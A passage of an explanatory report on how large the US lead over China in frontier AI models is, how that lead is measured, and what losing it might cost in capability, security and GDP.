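# The cost to the United States of losing its lead in frontier AI

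## What is a lead in frontier AI, and how large is the American one?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier models write software, prove theorems, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks with little supervision, and a new one usually overtakes the last within months. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, American companies have built every top-ranked model since 2023. Chinese companies have built the nearest rivals. Many American officials, executives and analysts say that losing the lead would seriously harm the United States, and would do more harm the later it happened, as AI improves. The size of that harm depends first on how large the lead is. Estimates published in 2026 range from under two months to about eight, and much of that spread comes from how people measure the lead.

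OpenAI (maker of the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) lead the American field, with Meta, Amazon and others behind them. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and the e-commerce group Alibaba (Qwen). All of them need compute (processing capacity, mainly advanced chips in data centres) to train models and run them for customers. American companies plan to spend far more on it. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) said that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion over three years.

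Training produces a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine what it does. A model is closed if the company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, and open-weight if the company publishes them for anyone to download, run and modify. Most top American models are closed and many top Chinese ones are open, but Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, and Alibaba has kept some of its Qwen models closed. Open models can be large. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, runs only on data-centre chips, almost all of them made by American firms, as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). The distinction between open and closed models affects the numbers below because several published estimates compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models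 with American ones. The best open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese, so the two comparisons are similar but not identical.

### Counting months

The most common way to measure the lead is to take a new Chinese model, find the first American model that did at least as well on the same tests, and count the time between them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this on 3 December for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 93 days earlier. (By 3 December the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368.) The same calculation gave 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. The gap grew because time had passed, though neither model had changed. Moonshot had in fact been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, as *Introducing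 Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that day, and counting to that date gives 52 days.

Models are also released at intervals, so a new model's score rarely matches an older one's exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) placed Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models. The gap was 5.3 months when measured from the weaker model, released in February 2026, and 4.4 months from the stronger one, released in March. It was 6.1 months when measured between smooth trend lines fitted to each country's best models.

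All of these figures look backward, measuring how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A planner may care more about the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach what the leader has today, which has to be forecast. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched on 7 April, until March 2027, a gap of eleven months with a 90% range of roughly nine to fourteen. That forecast may already be out of date. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rated about level with Mythos Preview, by early November. But Raschka used a different index, from a firm whose tests had given Kimi's predecessor more favourable results.

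### Comparing scores on one scale

The second method scores every model on a common scale and measures the gap between them. This is difficult because a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) stops distinguishing between models once most of them answer nearly every question correctly. Evaluators then replace it, so models from different years have scores on different tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, dealt with this by setting the best score of each era to 100. On that scale, DeepSeek's V3 was within a point and a half of OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024. OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, that same month.

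The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, borrows a solution from school examinations, where item response theory lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach. Each model *m* gets one number for capability, *C*. Each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty, *D*, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, *a*, for how sharply scores rise around that point. The predicted score is then

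score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the observed scores together. A model need not have taken every test, and a hard test that separates strong models counts for more in ranking them than an easy one that they all pass.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its *FAQ* says that only differences between scores are meaningful. According to the *FAQ*, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's "time horizon" when the index began. The evaluation group METR measures this horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026)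 in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Dividing a lead in points by the rate at which the best score rises gives the lead in months. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years, or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, a six-month lead is about 7 points. If the old relation between these scores and METR's measure still holds, a model 7 points ahead can handle tasks about two and a half times as long.

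The conversion between points and months is rough. Frontier scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering, according to a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024). Before then, a 7-point gain took about a year. Progress also comes in jumps. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should equal nearly seven months. Jumps can produce this mismatch. When the leader makes a large jump, the gap in points immediately grows by the full size of the jump, but a follower that scores anywhere between the leader's old and new models counts as only weeks behind.

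The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests Chinese models under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has its own scale for comparing models. The scale is based on results for individual tasks, whereas the ECI uses results for whole benchmarks. Each 400-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. CAISI (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10 to the power 460/400, or about 14. If the DeepSeek model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a chance of about 93%, and if the DeepSeek model has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have a chance of about 60%.

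### The estimates

CAISI concluded from those scores that DeepSeek V4, tested in April 2026, lagged the American frontier by about eight months. Its next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The table lists these findings with the other overall estimates.

| Date | Source | What it compares | Gap | Method |
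|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | ECI |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | About 8 months | Nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them non-public |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open and closed models since January | 4 months, 8 points | ECI |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI scale, nine benchmarks |
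| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and the US frontier | 1.2 to 2.9 months | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and the US frontier | 4.4 to 6.1 months | ECI, preliminary score |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public closed models | 3 months (93 days) | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |

The estimates in the table fall from eight months to three, but they can't be read as a trend because the rows use different measures. The ECI rows alone show much less movement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also puts the ECI gap between the best open and closed models at five points on 1 September, or about four months at the trend rate. Both sides have advanced since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index. If it is also level on the ECI, where Fable 5.1 scores 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*,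 2026), then it is 8 points behind Fable 5.2. That is nearly seven months at the trend rate, even though Fable 5.1 is only three months old.

Expert estimates are similar. McGuire put China six to eight months behind at the end of July. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a forecast that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. A lead of three to eight months covers the serious estimates for late 2026. The lead is closer to three months on everyday coding and office tasks, and closer to eight on problems that developers could not prepare for. It can also differ by field. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart report a gap of six to seven months between open and closed models.

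### Why the estimates disagree

The size of the measured lead depends largely on the choice of benchmarks. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 of them, and the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. But scaling01 counted 24 tests of vision or of agentic work (multi-step tasks with software tools) among the 35, and no demanding mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, Kimi K3 trailed an OpenAI model seven months older. Agentic tasks and short coding problems also make up 58% of the weight of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which scaling01 considers a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on that index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both at 53. Taken alone, these scores show near parity, but the tie between Astra and Fable 5.1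 is a reason to treat them with caution, because Epoch, using the ECI's data, puts the probability that Astra is the more capable of the two at 99%.

Percentages also make the follower look closer than it is. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's annual AI Index had found a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, and described it as near parity. When models score close to the maximum on a test, the test can show only small differences between them. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests against 100% for GPT-5.5, and 90% against 96% on a set of graduate-level science questions. But on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

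PortBench is also one of the tests that CAISI does not publish, and undisclosed tests consistently give larger gaps. V4 matches American models about two months old by DeepSeek's own figures, but one eight months old by CAISI's. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten behind on private ones. Public questions and answers can leak into training data, and developers can tune a model to the style of a well-known test. Clark suspected such tuning in Kimi K3 in *Import AI 465*, though he co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Kimi's developer. CAISI has a stake as well, since NIST describes it as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. However, CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. A stronger objection is that the list is short. CAISI gives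 five fields equal weight, and in the DeepSeek evaluation it measured abstract reasoning with a single non-public test, ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek V4 scored 46% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, so one puzzle set accounts for a good part of the eight-month gap.

Public comparisons leave out models that companies are still keeping private. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, and the launch reached only selected organisations. Raschka counts only public models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese companies also finish models before they release them, but outsiders cannot check how long before. scaling01 believes American companies hold theirs back longer because they test more thoroughly for safety. If so, the true lead is longer than the public one, perhaps by a month.

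The last source of disagreement is that a model's score depends on the instructions, software tools and computation the tester gives it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10% worse in mathematics without a special prompt that Z.ai supplies, so it used the prompt. It also capped the computation each model could spend on long tasks, which may lower the score of whichever model gains more from extra thinking time. These choices matter more as tasks get longer and more expensive to run. METR has measured models on such tasks for years, and its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

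### Leads in other things

A country can lead in AI models and trail in other parts of AI. The American lead in compute is much larger than its lead in models. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. With so much less compute, Chinese companies can struggle to serve their customers. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity. Chinese models stay close to American ones despite this shortage partly because of clever engineering and partly because of American inputs, including distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and smuggled chips.

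Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, Chan told the committee, but American companies earn far more from selling access to their models. Downloads also do not closely track quality. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it appeared in November 2025, but CAISI (2025) found that users downloaded it only a tenth as often in its first month as they had downloaded DeepSeek's R1, a much weaker model, in R1's first month. China is also adding electricity supply faster than the United States, with more than 540 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2025. Chan thinks American robotics firms may struggle to match China's scale of production.

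American companies, rather than the government, hold the country's lead in models. Officials do get some privileged access. For the GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. But testing a model is very different from using it across an army or a tax office, and even access for testing has depended largely on cooperation. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a national standards body for frontier AI in the summer of 2026, he suggested that companies begin by sharing models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If an agency takes six months to approve a new model, a six-month lead will be over before its staff can use it. Foreign customers who pay for a closed American model can use it on the day it comes out.

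### Three ways to lose it

"Losing the lead" can mean at least three outcomes, and their costs have little in common.

**Parity** is a state in which neither country's best models are meaningfully ahead. The lead might change hands with each release, or the scores might be too close for evaluators to rank the models. Epoch now estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another, and it gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A figure near 50% for the best Chinese and American models would be parity in a strict sense. The United States would still have models as good as anyone's, but it would no longer have them months before everyone else.

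**Falling some months behind** would mean that American companies match each Chinese advance after a delay, as Chinese companies now match American ones. Whether current trends lead there depends on the index. Scaling01's July trend lines cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. The delay would hurt less if Chinese developers kept publishing their weights, since American firms could run the better model as soon as it appeared. But a Chinese developer that was clearly ahead would have less reason to publish its weights.

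**Falling behind for good** means that the follower cannot close the gap however much it spends, because each advantage helps the leader gain the next. None of the measurements above shows this, and China's position since 2023 is evidence that a country can trail for years without being shut out. But when the gap is measured in months, the second and third outcomes look the same at first, since a country could be six months behind in either case until the gap begins to grow.

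## Why might the same lead be worth more as AI improves?

Many people expect a six-month lead in frontier AI to be worth far more in 2028 than in 2026. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a 2026 hearing that whoever fields the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win "not just the AI race itself but the 21st century", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Claims like his usually rely on some or all of five premises.

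1. Stronger models do more valuable things. A model that can run a research project is worth more than one that can draft an email.
2. Progress is quickening, so six months now covers more improvement than it used to.
3. Some abilities appear at thresholds. Below a certain level a model can't break into a well-defended computer network at all, and the first country to pass that level has the ability to itself for a while.
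4. AI speeds up other technologies, so a lead in models becomes a lead in chips, medicines and weapons.
5. An early advantage may become permanent, because the leader can use its AI to build the next generation of AI.

If stronger models are worth more and progress keeps accelerating, a six-month lag can do more harm each year, even if nothing else on the list is true. The claim that a lead would become permanent is much stronger, because it means a country that fell behind could never catch up.

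There is good evidence that AI progress has sped up, but it may have done so only once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on each of four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. For those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 and one for other models. The reasoning line was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change. The three measures that showed a speed-up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and training is easiest.

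Epoch AI estimates that frontier scores on the ECI rose 6 points a year before reasoning models and have risen 14 points a year since, so a six-month lead now means a gap of about 7 points, up from about 3. Progress has held steady at the faster rate, without accelerating further. Claude Fable 5.2's record score is about six points above that trend, but the jump is too recent to show whether the pace has changed again.

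### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the argument its best-known early form in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024, after OpenAI fired him. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI able to do essentially all human intellectual work) was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, soon afterwards. He also launched a fund to invest in AGI alongside the essays, as The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes, so he had a financial stake in the forecast.

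Aschenbrenner's chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the 1991 Gulf War to estimate what a lead in AI could be worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, in prepared positions, but a coalition with a technological lead that he put at 20 to 30 years destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. Aschenbrenner then supposed that billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, each year of lead would be worth at least ten years of ordinary progress, so two or three years would reproduce the Gulf War gap, and six months would be worth at least five years.

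If AI rapidly improves itself, he argued, a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones, and a country that was months behind could be "permanently left behind". He also valued a lead because it would give a country time to make its systems safe. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to do this and still be in front, but a country two months ahead would not dare to.

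Aschenbrenner's conclusion holds only if the leader keeps its secrets, because a lead that a rival can steal is not permanent. Yet he expected China to steal the key algorithms within 12 to 24 months, and to match American capabilities, unless the laboratories tightened their security very soon, according to a passage quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Two years later, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found the essays more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

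### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic restated the argument on 14 May 2026 in *2028*, a policy paper that describes two possible worlds. The company expects what it calls transformative AI, "a country of geniuses in a data center", to exist by 2028.

In the scenario with a commanding American lead, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip export controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China doesn't achieve anything like the breakthroughs of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Much of the world economy runs on American AI, and democracies set the rules for its use. In the neck-and-neck scenario, the loopholes are still open. Chinese models are a few months behind, but the Chinese government and Chinese firms have adopted them faster, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres provide cheap,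 slightly weaker models across much of the developing world.

In the neck-and-neck scenario, the United States still has better models, by about the same margin as in late 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a given lead gains value over time, since a lead of a few months should then be worth more in 2028 than it is now. Anthropic attributes the bad outcome to adoption instead, conceding that a country with somewhat weaker models could come out ahead by using them more widely and selling them more cheaply.

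In the paper, Anthropic argues that the stakes are rising mainly because of speed and feedback. It says that a government can deploy a new military capability in "weeks, not years", and that advanced models will shorten research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. It gives its own Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks, as an example of an ability that China might have had first. It also argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms that make the compute go further.

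Anthropic warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. The Trump administration had called its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race", and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* had already disputed that either country could achieve true dominance. But Anthropic also hopes to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that it is hubris to believe the United States can lock in its advantages.

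Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It sells access to closed models, and Chinese companies sell rival models for much less. Tighter chip controls and action against distillation would hold those companies back, and Anthropic also asks for government support for AI exports, which would help its sales abroad. This interest is a reason to check its argument carefully, but doesn't make the argument wrong. AI companies also don't all want the same policies. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes leading AI firms telling Washington that export and investment restrictions reduce the revenue they need to stay at the frontier.

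Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, replied to Anthropic within weeks in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He pointed out that people in the field had been telling him since 2017 that AGI was two years away, and that in January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. This argument is weaker than his evidence on adoption, because a forecast that slips by a year or two can still come true. Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, and all of them took a long time to spread. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He grants that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. But even a team of three engineers at OpenAI, building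 a product entirely from AI-written code, had to spend every Friday for a time cleaning up bad output.

### What a lag costs

A little algebra shows what the argument needs. Let V(t) be the value per year that a country gets from the best AI existing at time t, and let L be the follower's lag. The follower has today what the leader had L ago, so each year it forgoes

V(t) − V(t − L),

which is roughly L times the rate at which V is growing. The cost depends on how fast V is rising and not on how large it is. A country six months behind in an enormously valuable technology that has stopped improving loses nothing.

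If the value of AI, V, grows linearly by one unit a year, a half-year lag costs half a unit a year whether V is 1 or 100. The cost therefore shrinks as a share of V as V grows.

If V doubles every year, the follower has V divided by the square root of 2, or 71% of the leader's value, and forgoes the other 29%. That share never changes, but the amount doubles along with V. It is 0.29 when V is 1, 0.59 when V is 2 and 1.17 when V is 4. (Multiplying L by the current growth rate would give 35%, which is too high because V was growing more slowly at the start of the half-year.)

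The third possibility is an S-curve, on which V rises faster and faster and then levels out. Suppose V = 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−t)), with t in years, so that V starts at 1, almost doubles each year at first, and approaches a ceiling of 100.

| Years from start | Value of the best AI | Yearly cost of a six-month lag | Cost as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 29% |
| 3.5 | 10 | 2.7 | 27% |
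| 6.6 | 50 | 8.6 | 17% |
| 9.8 | 90 | 3.6 | 4% |
| 13.3 | 99 | 0.4 | 0.4% |

For the first few years, this curve is almost impossible to tell from endless doubling. The follower's loss then peaks about halfway up the curve and falls to almost nothing. Over the whole period, the follower loses about 50 units, or half a year's worth of the mature technology, because it gets everything the leader gets half a year late.

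A threshold adds a step to any of these curves. The follower loses nothing extra until the leader crosses the threshold. It then loses the full value of the new ability for the six months it takes to catch up. This loss may look small when averaged over a decade, but much can happen in six months if the ability is military.

Benchmarks don't settle which curve V follows. The ECI has recently risen at a steady rate, while METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On that trend, a model six months behind could handle tasks only 55% as long as those the leader could. The two measures are compatible, since a steady rise on one scale can be a steady doubling on another. But neither measures value. A model that can handle tasks twice as long might be worth ten times as much to its users, or only slightly more.

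The formula also shows that faster progress in other technologies adds less than it seems to. If the follower's scientists get each model six months late, they also make each AI-assisted discovery six months late. The follower is then six months behind in medicines and chips as well as in AI, which multiplies the cost of the lag without lengthening it.

The lag, L, lengthens only if the leader's gains feed back into its own AI faster than the follower can copy them. The cost of being behind then rises even if progress is linear. As the lag grows from half a year to one year and then two, the annual cost rises from 0.5 units to 1 and then 2. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, thinks self-improving AI could widen gaps in this way until followers never catch up, though he is writing about middle powers such as India and Japan rather than China. Researchers at RAND have modelled a similar process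 that works through the economy. The lag can also shrink. Lawfare argues that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up often pulls its competitors along. OpenAI took the lead with an architecture that Google had published in 2017. If progress doubles in speed and the lag halves, the cost of being behind stays the same.

### Growing in which sense?

"The costs are growing" can mean that the losses are getting larger in absolute terms, larger as a share of the economy, or less likely ever to be made up. One of these can be true without the others.

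The absolute cost of a fixed lag grows whenever V, the value of AI, accelerates. As a share of total output, the cost can grow for a long time and still have a limit. Suppose the rest of the economy stays at 100 while the value of AI starts at 1 and doubles every year. A six-month lag costs 0.3% of total output at first, 4% after four years and 16% after seven. The share can never exceed 29%, because a follower six months behind gets 29% less value from AI than the leader. If the value of AI grew linearly instead, the share would soon start to fall.

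The formula assumes that the follower eventually gets everything, so it leaves out irreversible losses. A loss is irreversible if the lag keeps growing, or if something happens during the lag that catching up cannot undo, such as a lost war or a customer building a business on a rival's system. JPMorganChase says the Biden administration put defensive measures first because it thought China might reach AGI before the United States, with irreversible consequences. The bank itself thinks China is gaining ground in the areas that are hardest to reverse. It lists China's strengths as including a widening advantage in energy and a growing share of the world market for open models.

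Absolute losses also differ from relative ones. An absolute loss is something a country goes without, such as a medicine that arrives six months late, while a relative loss is a worse position against a rival. If China drew level because its own laboratories had sped up, the United States would still have every model it has now. By the formula, it would lose nothing in absolute terms, but it would lose its whole lead over China. If China then moved ahead by the same margin, with V doubling yearly, an American advantage of 0.29V would become a deficit of 0.29V, a swing of 0.59V.

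The absolute loss is what matters for medicine and most office work, since an American hospital is no worse off when a Chinese one gets a better model. The relative loss matters more in war and espionage. People who agree about how fast AI is improving can therefore disagree about the stakes, if some are thinking about a delay for consumers and others about who would win a war.

### The "good enough" objection

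The opposing argument is that most jobs have a limit to how well anyone can do them, so once a model is close to that limit, a better one adds little for the buyer. Chinese and American models are already hard to tell apart at translating a document, summarising a report or answering a customer's question. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* concludes that models are becoming a commodity. The Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the American frontier at about a tenth of the price, and small Qwen models that run on an iPhone perform about as well as the best models of a year earlier.

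A slightly worse model can be the better buy if it is much cheaper. Suppose a perfect translation is worth $100. The leading model delivers 98% of that value and costs $10, while the follower's delivers 95% and costs $1. The buyer comes out $88 ahead with the leading model and $94 ahead with the follower's. In this case, a country using the follower's model loses nothing by being behind, and the leader has spent a great deal on a difference that few customers will pay for.

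The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* extends the objection to national power. It argues that AI advances continuously, with no single threshold that gives a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. The economic gains go to the country that first spreads AI through its industries, and armies need models that officials have tested, certified and built into working systems. Certification can take the American military more than a year, whereas the Chinese government reviews models before public release.

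The formula should include these delays, because the age of the models a country actually uses is its lag in models plus the time it takes to adopt them. Suppose the American army takes a year to adopt a new model and China's takes three months. If Chinese models are six months behind, the Chinese army would be using technology nine months old and the American army technology twelve months old, putting China's army three months ahead. But it is far from clear that China adopts faster. Ding notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he thinks the American military probably leads the world in drawing on private firms to adopt the technology. If he is right, slow adoption delays the benefits of an American lead but does not give them to China.

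The objection is strongest for a fixed list of jobs. Each job follows its own S-curve, and a lag makes almost no difference once the curve has flattened. But stronger models can also do jobs that no earlier model could, and each starts a new curve. If the new jobs are worth more than the old ones, total value can keep accelerating even as one task after another becomes a cheap commodity. On PortBench, CAISI's program-rewriting test, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. If each success were worth $100 and prices were as in the translation example, the buyer would come out ahead by an average of $68 per attempt with the leader's model and $43 with the follower's.

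Some jobs also have no fixed level at which a model is good enough, because it has to keep up with whatever the opponent has. A model that defends a network well against last year's attacks may fail against this year's. Trading firms and intelligence services face the same problem.

### What each side has to defend

The argument that the same lead will be worth more as AI improves depends on the premise that further capability keeps adding value at an increasing rate. Past progress on benchmarks doesn't establish this, because test scores can climb steadily while the benefit to users levels off. The stronger conclusion, that the United States must not fall behind even once, also depends on the claim that a lead would become permanent. Its proponents have to explain why a follower that has stayed within months of the leader since 2023 would no longer be able to keep up.

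People on the "good enough" side have to show that AI will run out of new tasks to take on, or that those tasks will be worth less than the ones it already does. They can accept that AI as a whole matters, because their claim is only about the last six months of progress. In military rivalry, they must also show that a small difference between models rarely decides a contest, or that armies adopt new models too slowly for the difference to matter in battle.

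In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, and Tal Feldman set out scenarios based on whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", brilliant at some things and poor at others, and whether rivals can copy breakthroughs quickly. If superintelligence is possible and easy to copy, no lead would last, but they still advise the United States to stay at the frontier because even a short period in which only a rival had superintelligence would be dangerous. If AI stays bounded and copying is hard, they expect a grinding contest with high stakes, though lower than in any world with superintelligence.

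## What would the United States lose in income, markets and influence abroad?

Losing the lead could cost Americans money in three ways and reduce their government's influence abroad. First, productivity would grow more slowly if businesses had to use worse models or wait longer for good ones, and workers and consumers throughout the economy would bear that loss. Second, American AI and cloud companies would lose rents, the profits above a normal return that a company earns while competitors can't match its product. Their owners and staff would bear most of that loss, and the Treasury would collect less tax. Third, investors who bought AI shares expecting future rents would lose savings, and the firms that build and equip data centres would lose orders. Washington would also have less influence over countries that rely on American AI.

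These losses need not happen at the same time. If foreign AI only matched American AI, American users would be no worse off, but American companies might already have lost much of their power to charge high prices.

### What a delay would cost

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, collects nine estimates of how much AI will add to GDP, eight of which are in the table below. Three come from academic papers (by Acemoglu, by Alonso and colleagues, and by Aldasoro and colleagues), one from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, and four from the firms Oxford Economics, McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and PwC. The last column adds what a six-month delay would cost the United States each year if the gains arrived evenly.

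| Estimate | Effect on GDP | Period | Region | Yearly cost of a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9 to 1.6% | 10 years | US | $14 to 26 billion |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% | 10 years | US | $24 billion |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8 to 4% | 8 years | US | $36 to 80 billion |
| McKinsey | 2.4 to 4.1% | Long run | Global | No date to calculate from |
| Alonso and colleagues | 4.7 to 19.5% | Long run | US | No date to calculate from |
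| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 10 years | Global | $112 billion |
| PwC | 1 to 15% | 10 years | Global | $16 to 240 billion |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20 to 45% | 10 years | US | $320 to 720 billion |

If AI adds 7% to GDP evenly over ten years, it adds 0.7% a year. A country that always gets its AI six months late misses half a year's gain, or 0.35% of GDP. American GDP is about $32 trillion a year, so the loss is about $112 billion, or some $840 per household. If AI adds only 0.9%, the lowest estimate, the loss is 0.045% of GDP, or $14 billion (about $110 per household). If it adds 45%, the highest estimate, the loss is 2.25% of GDP, or $720 billion (about $5,400 per household). The loss recurs every year for as long as the gains and the lag continue.

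The highest cost estimate is fifty times the lowest because economists disagree about how much work AI will take over. Acemoglu assumed that within ten years AI could profitably do about 5% of all tasks and would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a rise in productivity of about 0.7%, and extra investment brings the gain in GDP to between 0.9 and 1.6%. Aldasoro and colleagues get 20 to 45% by assuming that AI affects every sector at least somewhat. Alonso and colleagues give a range because the United States would gain more if AI mostly replaced unskilled workers than if it mostly replaced skilled ones. Most of the estimates are also older than the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024, but newer estimates aren't always higher. Penn Wharton's, from September 2025, is one of the lowest.

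The Council thinks the lowest few estimates are probably wrong already, because AI-related investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. That doesn't follow, because the 1.3% doesn't include any gain in productivity, as the Council's footnote explains. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the centre is never put to productive use.

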